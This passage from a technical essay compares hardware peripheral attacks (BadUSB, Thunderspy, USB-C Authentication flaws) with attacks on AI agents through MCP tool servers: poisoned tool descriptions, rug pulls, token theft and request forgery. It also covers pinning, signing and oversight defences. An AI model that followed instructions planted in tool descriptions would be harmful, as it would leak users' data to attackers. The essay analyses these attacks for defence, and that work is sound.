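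Pinning the web address would detect a move to a different host, like the 370 in Kraishan's census. It wouldn't detect a new owner who bought the company and kept the address, or an attacker who broke into the original machine. USBGuard has the same weakness when an attacker reprograms an approved drive. But a drive's owner can store it where nobody else can alter it, whereas a remote server's operator can change the server at any time.

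A company can reduce this risk by running the server's code on its own machines, where it can pin the package. But many remote servers provide access to their operator's own service, so users have to trust the operator anyway. Limits on where an agent may send data are still useful in that case because they don't depend on the server remaining trustworthy.

### What the 2026 caching rules cover

The July 2026 revision of MCP added caching rules, which set how long a client may treat its saved copy of a tool list as current. The rules do not require a new approval when the list changes.

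Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) says that a client should fetch a tool list again when it next needs it after the lifetime set by the server has expired. If the server changes its tools sooner, it can send a notice that immediately invalidates the client's copy, but clients receive these notices only if they subscribe, which is optional. A client that fetches a poisoned list and passes it straight to the model complies with the caching rules.

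The server's operator chooses the cache lifetime, so a long one doesn't protect against a dishonest operator. A short one isn't necessarily safe either, because the model may read a different description for each task. The default is zero, according to *Caching hints* in Model Context Protocol's documentation for the official Python library, which lets a client fetch the tool list every time it needs it.

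Still, the rules make pinning easier to build. A client can compare hashes each time it fetches the tool list. The July revision also recommends that servers return their tools in a consistent order, which prevents reordering alone from changing the hash. Long lists can arrive in several pages, each with its own lifetime, and the server may change something between pages. A client that wants a consistent copy should therefore refetch all the pages from the beginning before it computes the hash.

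Servers can also mark a list as public, so a gateway can keep one copy and send it to many users. If the gateway compares that copy with the approved hash, a single check protects everyone behind it. If it doesn't, one poisoned list can reach all of them, and they may keep receiving it until the copy expires, even after the operator corrects the original.

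## Proving who made a device or runs a server

An allowlist is weak if devices identify themselves with numbers that anyone can copy. A digital signature is much harder to forge. The manufacturer puts a private key, a secret number, inside the device and publishes a matching public key. The device signs a message with the private key, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature was made with the private key and that the message hasn't changed since. An attacker who copies the device's serial number still doesn't have its private key.

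Authentication can establish who made a device or runs a server, who is asking to use a service, or whether content has changed since its author signed it, but not whether any of them is safe. A well-known manufacturer can ship carelessly written firmware, and a developer can sign a tool server that steals email. In their work on authentication, USB's designers focused mainly on proving who made a device, while MCP's maintainers have focused mainly on proving who is calling a server.

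### How a USB-C device proves its identity

In 2016, two years after arguing that attackers would need physical access to a device, the USB Implementers Forum (USB-IF) and its partners introduced USB Type-C Authentication. Tian and colleagues describe it as a response to rogue chargers and cables. According to its specification, it provides assurance that a product is of a particular type, comes from a particular manufacturer and belongs to a particular organisation.

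The scheme uses certificates, which are signed statements that link a public key to a name. The USB-IF signs certificates for manufacturers, and they sign certificates for their devices. A computer can follow this chain from the device back to the USB-IF. Other organisations can start chains of their own, and one device can hold up to eight, each with its own private key. The check has four steps:

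1. The computer asks for a hash of each certificate chain. If it has already verified a chain with that hash, it can skip the next step.
2. It reads the chain and verifies the signatures.
3. It sends a challenge containing 32 random bytes, so that the device can't reuse an old response.
4. The device returns a signed response, which includes a hash of all its USB descriptors. The computer checks the signature with the public key from the certificate.

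The hash of the descriptors seems meant to tie the signature to the device's functions. Chargers that communicate only about power send zeros instead of the hash.

### Why the guarantees failed

Tian and colleagues analysed revision 1.0 of the specification with ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for possible attacks. In their model, the attacker could control the device's firmware, as in BadUSB. They simplified the model by giving the device one key instead of eight and assuming that the computer's certificate checks always succeeded.

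They tested whether the private key stays secret, and whether a successful authentication guarantees both the device's original configuration and its true identity, meaning that it used its own certificate and key.

The key stayed secret because no message in the protocol contains it. The other two guarantees failed, at first because of the shortcut in step 1. Certificate chains are public, so a hostile device could compute the hash of a chain the computer had already verified. In the model, the computer then treated the hostile device as a known one. The device could report any functions unless the computer had saved the original ones for comparison.

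Removing the shortcut didn't help, because hostile firmware could ignore the protected key and sign with one the attacker had written into the firmware. The attack would be harder in practice than in the model, because a real computer would check the certificate. The attacker would need a certificate that the computer accepts, perhaps from a manufacturer that had leaked a key.

The team read the specification by hand and found a weakness that an attacker can exploit without a second key. The signing hardware signs whatever descriptors the firmware supplies. A reprogrammed flash drive can therefore add a keyboard function, hash its new descriptors and have its genuine key sign the result. The certificate can't reveal the added function, because it can list a charger's voltage and current but not a data device's functions. The computer correctly identifies the company that made the drive, but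 the drive can still type commands.

Both guarantees held once the team assumed that the device's firmware was trustworthy. A manufacturer can provide trustworthy firmware by signing it and having the device reject any other firmware. USB Type-C Authentication therefore works only on devices that already resist BadUSB.

The specification has other gaps. Computers ignore the expiry dates on device certificates and can't revoke a certificate after its key leaks. Manufacturers are supposed to protect the keys against more than ten kinds of attack, some of which require laboratory equipment, and Tian and colleagues doubted that a $10 product could do this. A phone can't use the scheme to check the computer it is plugged into, because only the computer can challenge a data device. An attacker can also avoid authentication by plugging in an older device through an adapter, unless the owner refuses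 every product that can't authenticate.

### Adoption since 2018

In 2018 Tian and colleagues knew of two commercial products that supported the scheme. In January 2019 USB-IF launched a certificate programme, run by the security company DigiCert, for what it still called an optional protocol. A company needs its own USB vendor number to apply. The certificate attests to the holder's identity, according to USB-IF, but does not assess the company's firmware.

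The protocol has changed little. USB-IF's *USB Authentication Specification Rev. 1.0 with ECN and Errata* (2019) is still revision 1.0, with corrections up to 7 January 2019. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes revision 1.0, which Tian and colleagues analysed, as an international standard, *Universal Serial Bus interfaces for data and power* (2018). That standard is still in its first edition, and IEC now plans to leave the text unchanged until 2031 rather than 2026.

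Support for USB Authentication is also still voluntary. USB-IF's logo rules of January 2026 require an authentication test only "if USB Authentication is supported" (USB-IF, 2026), so a product can carry a USB logo without supporting it. Ten years after the scheme was introduced, a computer that required authentication would probably reject a lot of ordinary hardware.

DMTF, an industry group that writes standards for managing computer hardware, derived some of its newer standard, the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), from USB Authentication, according to its *PMCI Security Architecture* (2019). SPDM also supports requests for measurements, which are hashes or similar records of the device's firmware. That addresses the weakness in the USB scheme, provided the firmware can't falsify its own measurement.

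de Freitas, Simplicio and colleagues (2026), in *A UEFI System with SPDM to Protect Against Unauthorized Device Connections*, built a computer that uses SPDM to check every USB and PCIe device as it starts. Each device also authenticates the computer. If a device fails, the computer doesn't use it during startup. The checks increased the number of processor instructions during this stage by 13 percent and the number of processor cycles by 8 percent.

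The team had to emulate the whole system because manufacturers were still designing and producing hardware that supports SPDM. A flash drive plugged in after startup would need a similar check in the operating system. The computer also needs a record of the expected measurements, so somebody must maintain a list of good firmware versions for every product, much as a company that pins tool servers has to review their updates.

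### Copied Thunderbolt identities

In Thunderbolt 2, Intel added a feature called Security Levels, which let users approve particular devices. Intel also promised "cryptographic authentication of connections" to stop other devices from impersonating the approved ones. When Markettos and colleagues published Thunderclap, Intel recommended the list of approved devices as one defence.

In 2020 Björn Ruytenberg, a master's student at Eindhoven University of Technology, showed that the list was unreliable. His Thunderspy attacks could fabricate Thunderbolt identities and copy those of devices the user had approved, even with the cryptographic check turned on. He told Cursor, the university's news site, that he had found "essentially nothing resembling modern cryptography" (*TU/e security researchers find fatal vulnerabilities in Thunderbolt*).

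A Thunderspy attacker needed about five minutes alone with the computer and a way to open its case. That rules out most remote criminals, but not someone who can get into a hotel room or an office at night. The earlier Thunderclap attack needed the user to approve a hostile device, whereas Thunderspy could make a hostile device look like one the user had already approved.

Ruytenberg reported seven vulnerabilities, which affected all computers with Thunderbolt shipped between 2011 and 2020, some only partially. He concluded that software couldn't repair them. Intel confirmed the findings but offered no remedy for existing machines beyond Kernel DMA Protection, which only some computers sold since 2019 had. That feature limits an impostor's access to memory but doesn't stop it from trying attacks like BadUSB. Intel has required the feature for certification since Thunderbolt 4.

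### Who is calling an MCP server

MCP's authorisation rules use OAuth, a standard that lets an application access someone's account without receiving the password. The user logs in at an authorisation server, which gives the client a token. The client sends the token with each request, and the tool server uses it to determine what the client may do.

Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, traces how these rules developed.

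| MCP version | Main change to authorisation |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | No rules; developers chose their own method |
| March 2025 | A framework based on OAuth 2.1 |
| June 2025 | Clients must name the server for which they want a token |
| November 2025 | Client metadata documents become a recommended way to register a client |
| July 2026 | Clients must check who issued a login response; credentials work with one issuer only; MCP deprecates dynamic client registration |

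The June 2025 change protects against a hostile server that collects tokens meant for other services. Suppose an agent uses a hostile weather server and a legitimate mail server. If the mail server accepted the token the client sent to the weather server, the weather server's operator could use it to read the user's mail. When each token specifies its intended server, the mail server can reject tokens meant for the weather server.

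The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol addresses mix-up attacks. After a login, a client receives a short-lived code, which it exchanges for a token. In a mix-up attack, the client gets the code from a legitimate authorisation server but sends it to a malicious one. The revision recommends that authorisation servers identify themselves when they return the code, and it requires clients to check that identity before using the code. Because the server's part is only a recommendation, some servers may not send an identity for the client to check.

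A client also receives its own credentials when it registers with an authorisation server. Under the new rules, it may use them only with the server that issued them. Otherwise, a hostile server could collect credentials that work at a legitimate one.

Registration is changing too. With dynamic client registration, a client can register with an unfamiliar authorisation server under any name, much as a USB device reports its own descriptor. A client metadata document instead ties the name to a web address, where the client's developer publishes the document and the authorisation server fetches it. The document lists the client's name and the addresses to which a login may return.

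An impostor can copy the document but can't publish it at the developer's address. The protection is weaker for desktop programs because their logins return to an address on the user's computer, where another program could be listening. Dynamic registration still works, but the maintainers plan to remove it.

### Permission to call a server and reasons to trust it

Most of these rules help a server decide whether to accept a client, whereas the problem with peripherals was whether the computer should accept the device. A user can log in to a hostile weather server with every OAuth check working, and the server can then send a poisoned tool description.

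The encryption that protects ordinary web traffic gives a client some proof of a remote server's identity by confirming that the client has reached the domain it requested. This stops an impostor at another address, but the user still has to know whether the domain's owner is trustworthy. Local servers have no domain, so clients can't check them this way.

There is still a case for MCP's priorities. OWASP, a foundation that publishes lists of common software risks, has a top ten for MCP. Dhamsania reports that only two of the ten categories concern text that an agent reads and acts on, while the others include credentials, permissions and identity. The count doesn't show how much harm each category causes, but good authorisation can also limit the damage from poisoned text. If the agent's token for a mail server permits only reading, no tool description can make the agent send email through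 that server.

### Servers with no OAuth login

Many MCP servers on the open internet don't use the protocol's authorisation framework. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) searched for servers in eleven sources, including package libraries, MCP directories, public certificate records and internet-wide scans. Four rounds of measurement in July 2026, each with up to 4,110 candidate addresses, confirmed 640 working MCP servers. Padilla tested 414 of them for security weaknesses, and 91.8 percent, or about 380, had no OAuth login.

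Sohail had found almost the opposite, since most of the remote servers that responded required a login. The two samples probably contain different kinds of server. Of the 464 servers confirmed in Padilla's third round, 41.6 percent had disappeared three days later, which suggests that many were experiments rather than established services. Servers that require a login are also harder to test from outside, so a sample of tested servers probably overrepresents open ones.

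The 91.8 percent figure therefore can't be applied to all MCP servers. The internet-scanning company Censys had counted more than 21,000 public ones by May 2026, and a few popular servers account for most use. The lack of OAuth also doesn't always matter. A server that only returns public weather data may not need a login, and others may authenticate users another way, such as with a fixed key.

But some of the exposed servers were plainly dangerous. Across the 640 servers, Padilla counted 687 tools that could run shell commands without access controls. The tests also found 68 vulnerabilities serious enough to report, including one that let a caller tamper with database queries. The immediate risk is to the servers' operators, but users are also at risk because someone who takes over a server can rewrite its tool descriptions.

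### Signed tool definitions and verified names

In 2025, Manish Bhatt, Vineeth Sai Narajala and Idan Habler proposed the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI), a way to authenticate the tools themselves. The provider signs each tool's definition, which includes the version number and the permissions the tool needs. The host application verifies the signature before showing the tool to the user or the model. If the provider releases a new version or asks for more permissions, the user has to approve the tool again.

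Pinning a hash detects changes to a tool list, and a signature adds proof of who made them. If an attacker breaks into a gateway and edits a description there, the signature no longer matches. If the provider makes a routine update, the application can confirm that it came from the same provider, but someone still has to review the new text.

ETDI has not become part of the core protocol. The July 2026 release announcement lists several changes to authorisation but no signatures on tool definitions. A provider that signed them anyway would benefit little until host applications checked the signatures, and host applications have little reason to check while few providers sign.

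Verified names are more widely adopted, because the official MCP registry requires them. A developer must log in to a GitHub account to publish under a name based on that account, and must prove control of a web domain to use a name based on that domain. This makes it hard to publish under a company's domain without its consent, but anyone can still put the company's name in the second half of a server's name, after their own account name. People can also install a server directly from a package library without using the registry.

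### What signatures would have changed

Proof of identity would have helped most clearly with postmark-mcp, an unofficial copy of Postmark's tool server. A host application that required proof of control over Postmark's domain would have refused the package from its first version. A signature showing only that every version came from the same developer would not have helped, because one developer published both the harmless versions and the malicious one.

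A signature covering a server's whole configuration entry could also have exposed the swapped command in the Cursor flaw, but Cursor's fix does that more simply.

Signatures would be more useful for the 370 servers in Kraishan's census that moved to a different host. If the new host's tool definitions were signed with the old key, the move was probably planned. If they weren't, the application could stop and ask the user. An attacker who stole the key along with the server would still pass this check, which is a reason to keep signing keys off the machine that runs the server.

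Invariant Labs' poisoned addition tool would have passed any signature check, because the person who wrote the malicious description also ran the server. Verified identity might help find that person afterwards or deter a company with a reputation to lose, but it would do little against someone who registers a new domain for each attack.

Signing also creates keys that attackers can steal. Stuxnet's drivers were signed with keys stolen from two hardware companies, so Windows accepted them as those companies' software. The certificate authority could revoke the certificates once researchers had found the malware. USB Type-C Authentication has no way to revoke the certificate of a device whose key has leaked, and a signing system for agent tools would need revocation from the start.

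## Who is expected to prevent these attacks

Someone has to build and enable each of the defences described so far. For both peripherals and agent tools, organisations that could have done this have often said it was someone else's job.

### USB's designers and their customers

The first USB specification did not contain the word "security", and Tian and colleagues found almost nothing about it in the 650 pages of USB 2.0. In 2014 the USB Implementers Forum (USB-IF) said that security was outside the specification's scope. It left manufacturers to decide whether to build protections into their products, and said consumers should make sure that their devices came from "a trusted source" and that only trusted sources interacted with them.

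Neither manufacturers nor buyers were in a good position to prevent these attacks. A manufacturer that locked a flash drive's firmware would have paid for a protection that buyers couldn't see. A careful buyer could choose a reputable brand, but BadUSB worked on ordinary drives that people already owned.

By 2016 the USB-IF had changed its position and introduced USB Type-C Authentication. As in 2014, it let manufacturers decide whether to include such protection.

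### Responses to Thunderclap

From 2016 onwards, the Thunderclap researchers reported their findings to operating system makers, who disagreed about whether they were responsible for defending against hostile devices. The FreeBSD Project asked for a copy of the paper but said that malicious peripherals were outside its threat model, the set of attacks a project commits to defending against. Its position had some justification, because FreeBSD ignored Thunderbolt devices plugged in while it was running.

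Linux's security team, by contrast, counted such attacks among the threats it should handle. According to The Register's *Thunder, thunder, thunder... Thunderclap*, the team found the problem hard to solve because Linux has so many different drivers. Intel contributed the fix for Thunderbolt ports.

Apple and Microsoft each fixed only part of the problem. The Register noted that Microsoft also did not yet have documentation to help driver developers defend against a hostile device.

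With these gaps still open, the researchers gave users much the same advice as the USB-IF had. On the Thunderclap website, they tell people not to connect devices whose origin they don't know or trust. They say that disabling the Thunderbolt ports would protect users best, but concede that most people need those ports. They meant this advice as a stopgap. Theodore Markettos told The Register that operating systems should treat peripherals as warily as they treat data from the internet.

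### Five reports, five rejections

Before publishing their study of tool poisoning, Shaikh and Montaruli filed five reports with four organisations about weaknesses in how software handles MCP tools. The organisations rejected all five reports.

| Software | Subject of the report | Reason for the rejection |
|---|---|---|
| MCP's official SDK | Rug pulls | The host application should review tool calls; a notification that the attacker controls can't protect anyone |
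| LangChain, first report | Authenticity of data from servers | The library should pass on MCP data exactly as it arrives and is the wrong place for validation |
| LangChain, second report | Calls to MCP tools skip validation against the input schema | The software works as intended |
| AutoGen, from Microsoft | Changes to a tool's schema | The attacker must already control the server, and AutoGen's documentation describes servers as trusted |
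| Haystack, from deepset | Tool poisoning | Users configure which servers to trust and should vet them like any other outside service |

deepset did promise to explain the risk more clearly in its documentation. The other replies, as Shaikh and Montaruli quote them, offered no change.

Shaikh and Montaruli conclude that every layer passes responsibility to the next, until only the model is left to resist the attack. No model provider guarantees by contract that its model will resist, and any update could change how well it does.

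### How good are the reasons?

LangChain's reason has merit. Many applications use the same library for different purposes, and a library that edited tool descriptions would break some harmless tools whose text resembled an attack. Shaikh and Montaruli's own scanner produced false alarms and missed more than half of their attack scenarios. Developers who believed the library had removed the danger might also neglect better defences. The host application has the user's request and can prompt the user for more information, so it can assess a tool call better than a library that only carries the data.

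The argument that users choose their servers is also reasonable, especially for local servers. A malicious local server whose access isn't restricted can steal files without manipulating the model, so checking the server's description wouldn't prevent the theft.

But many users have little basis for the choice. Servers reach them as packages, registry entries or configuration files shared by colleagues, so an attacker only has to publish a server that someone installs. The official registry doesn't record tool descriptions, so users can't read them there before installing a server. Someone who installs a calculator also trusts it only with arithmetic, not with deciding where their emails go. deepset's comparison with other outside services leaves out the fact that ordinary code treats a service's response as data, while a model may follow it as an instruction.

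LangChain's argument is a good reason not to edit descriptions, but it doesn't fully justify the rejections either. A library can pass descriptions on unchanged and still store a hash of each one, then alert the application when a description changes. Shaikh and Montaruli ask for this, and none of the frameworks they examined does it. MCP's maintainers were right that a notification from an attacker protects nobody, but the client would compute this hash itself. The argument also doesn't explain why LangChain skips schema validation, since checking a call against the server's own schema wouldn't change anything the server sent.

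### What the July 2026 revision leaves to developers

In July 2026, MCP's maintainers removed sessions from the protocol. Software had been able to use sessions to keep track of who was doing what. The release candidate announcement told developers, "The protocol no longer manages that state for you".

In *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, Kale (2026) argues that this moves security enforcement from the protocol to developers. Kale's main example is the identifier that now replaces a session, such as a shopping basket number. The title overstates the danger, because a stolen identifier works as a credential only if the server doesn't check who sent it. But each server's developer has to write that check.

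Other duties come with the new features:

- When a server needs an answer from the user partway through a call, it can give the client a record of the unfinished work and receive it back with the answer. The server has to verify that nobody altered the record in between.
- A server that runs long jobs must tie each job to a user's identity, because there is no longer a session to tie it to. The maintainers removed the request that listed a client's jobs because servers couldn't limit it safely without sessions.
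- Servers can now send interactive pages for the host application to display. The host application has to confine any script in them, and server developers have to keep attackers from storing scripts there.
- Input schemas can refer to other documents. Software that reads a schema must not fetch outside documents automatically, and should limit how long it spends on validation.

The security company Akamai reviewed the design before its release. SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026) reported that Akamai credited the revision with removing some older risks, including unsolicited prompts from servers. Akamai also warned that an attacker could start resource-intensive jobs and abandon them, so operators need to limit each client's resource use.

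Even after the maintainers repair a flaw in their SDK, developers may have more to do. On 20 October 2026, the maintainers published five security advisories for the TypeScript SDK. KIberblick's *MCP-SDK* (2026) reports that installing the update is not enough to fix three of the flaws. One could send a client's response to a different client, and developers have to change their own code to prevent it. Another let a server accept login tokens meant for a different service until its developer changed a setting. The token flaw also affected older versions of the SDK, so the July redesign can't have caused all of these problems. Local servers that communicate through standard input and output were not affected.

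### What US government guidance asks

The US National Security Agency (NSA) also expects the organisations that build and use MCP products to do most of the work. In guidance announced on 20 May, two months before the revision, the NSA describes MCP's security as "highly dependent on implementation discipline rather than protocol guarantees" (NSA, 2026).

The NSA makes nine recommendations. Besides sandboxing tools, it says, organisations should choose maintained servers, keep tools for public and sensitive data apart, and check every parameter before a tool runs. They should treat each tool's output as untrusted, even when they have vetted the tool, and record every call with its exact parameters and the identities involved. The agency also advises them to keep an inventory of their servers, install security fixes and scan their own networks for unapproved servers. It suggests sending outgoing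 data through a filtering proxy that permits only specified addresses.

A company can follow most of these recommendations with ordinary security software, but not the one to sign messages and give them an expiry time. MCP doesn't define such signatures, so the client and the server would both have to support the same extension, and a company can't make an outside operator adopt it.

The guidance is voluntary. A large organisation with a security team may follow all nine recommendations, but a small one that wants an agent to read its calendar probably won't. The NSA also says that MCP needs clearer specifications, which only the maintainers can provide.

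### The same flaw in five servers

Some MCP tools fetch a web address that the agent supplies. If the server doesn't check where the address leads, anyone who can influence the agent can make the server contact systems inside its owner's network that outsiders can't reach. Security researchers call this server-side request forgery.

In May 2026 Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent researcher, argued that the problem was structural and predicted that teams with no shared code or owner would all make this mistake. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* that by October five organisations had each fixed it after Mohiuddin reported it to them: Google, the bank JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang.

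Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases cleaned up the input it received, as NVD's *CVE-2026-14540 Detail* records, but it followed redirects without restriction and never checked the final destination. Google's fix lets operators allow or block ranges of addresses. In JPMorgan's server, one tool checked addresses against a list of approved domains, but another fetched any address it was given. JPMorgan had copied the server from an Amazon project that never fetched addresses supplied by callers, so the flaw was introduced in the copy, and fixing the original wouldn't have fixed it.

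Google published an official record of its flaw on 31 July, *Server-Side Request Forgery via Unrestricted HTTP Redirection in MCP Toolbox* (MITRE, 2026). Mohiuddin's account is the main source for several of the other cases. He also says five US federal servers, including one for veterans' benefit claims, have unresolved findings.

Finding request forgery in five places shows that these servers had no shared component through which one repair could protect them all. It doesn't prove that MCP's design causes the problem, because request forgery is old in web software. In June, *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026) had proposed security advice for developers. It is an Internet-Draft, a document that anyone can submit to the internet's main standards body. It states that MCP's specification sets no binding security requirements,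 but the specification does set some, such as its rules on logins.

### Why some fixes spread

Microsoft's AutoRun change worked on a large scale because Microsoft controlled the default, could update computers people already owned, and removed little that users needed. Later fixes for peripherals met fewer of these conditions.

| Fix | Who decided whether it was on | Equipment already in use | What users lost |
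|---|---|---|---|
| AutoRun off for USB drives | Microsoft | Windows updates delivered it | Some installers no longer started by themselves |
| Kernel DMA Protection | Microsoft and each PC manufacturer | Needed new firmware from the manufacturer | Some devices wait until the user signs in |
| USB Type-C Authentication | Each maker of devices or computers | Older devices can't authenticate | Requiring it would exclude a lot of ordinary hardware |

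No single company controls the defaults for MCP. The maintainers come closest through their SDKs, and they can act quickly. According to the Model Context Protocol announcement, they updated the TypeScript, Python, Go and C# SDKs on the day of the July release. But an SDK doesn't determine when a host application asks the user for approval or which tools the application offers to the model.

Even a developer who controls a default may hesitate to change it. Google's Toolbox gained a setting that limits which host names it will answer to. This helps against DNS rebinding, in which a malicious web page gets the user's browser to send requests to a server on the user's own network. Averlon's *CVE-2026-11624* reports that Google left the setting open to every host so that existing installations would keep working, and added a warning at startup. It rates the weakness 9.4 out of 10. Microsoft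 took years to make the opposite choice with AutoRun.

Whether updates reach existing users depends on the kind of server. The operator of a remote server can fix it once for everyone, which no maker of flash drives could do. Local servers and company installations need someone to install each update, and the NSA notes that many popular servers no longer have active maintainers. A flaw in the Python SDK let malicious servers steal login credentials, and the SDK's maintainers had to release the fix as both version 1.30.0 and version 2.2.0, according to The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026).

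Old versions of the protocol also stay in use. Anthropic introduced support for the July revision gradually across its products. According to Flavio Copes' *Stateless MCP*, older clients and servers can stay on earlier versions, so improved rules protect only connections where both sides have adopted them.

Some fixes remove more function than others. Few servers need to fetch addresses inside their owner's network for a stranger, so blocking such requests removes little function. Withholding every changed tool description until someone reviews it removes much more. Cursor's fix for swapped commands was easier because the company controlled the approval rule in its own editor and users lost little except some time on extra prompts. The fix came out 13 days after the report. A host application's maker can therefore meet these conditions for its own users, even though nobody can meet them for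 MCP as a whole.

### The twelve-month window

Under a policy adopted in 2026, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol must keep a feature in the specification for at least twelve months after the release that first marks it as deprecated. After that, they can remove it in the next revision, but they don't have to.

Sampling, for example, lets a server request text from the host application's model. The maintainers deprecated it on 28 July 2026. They can't remove it until the first revision released on or after 28 July 2027, so it will still be in the revision due on 30 March 2027.

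For an active security risk that can't be repaired in place, the maintainers can shorten the notice period to 90 days, but it still starts only when a revision comes out. If they deprecated a dangerous feature in the March 2027 revision, they could remove it on 28 June at the earliest.

The protocol's maintainers used to remove features faster. In 2025 they added a way to send several requests in one batch, then removed it less than three months later without notice. The new deprecation policy gives developers time to adapt but keeps risky features available for longer. The official SDKs must mark deprecated features in their code and should warn programs that use them. Developers who neither use those SDKs nor read the list of changes get no warning.

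The window is still shorter than the nearly two years between Microsoft's AutoRun announcement and the wide release of the update. It also applies only to removing features. The maintainers can fix an SDK at any time, and a host application can start comparing tool descriptions immediately, without a protocol change.

A company with a popular product can also refuse to work with anything outdated, as Riot Games did when it kept some players out of Valorant until they updated their motherboards. The companies that run directories of MCP servers could similarly drop any server with a known, unfixed flaw. That would pressure developers to fix flaws in the 950 or so servers in Claude's directory, but not in the tens of thousands that people can install from elsewhere.
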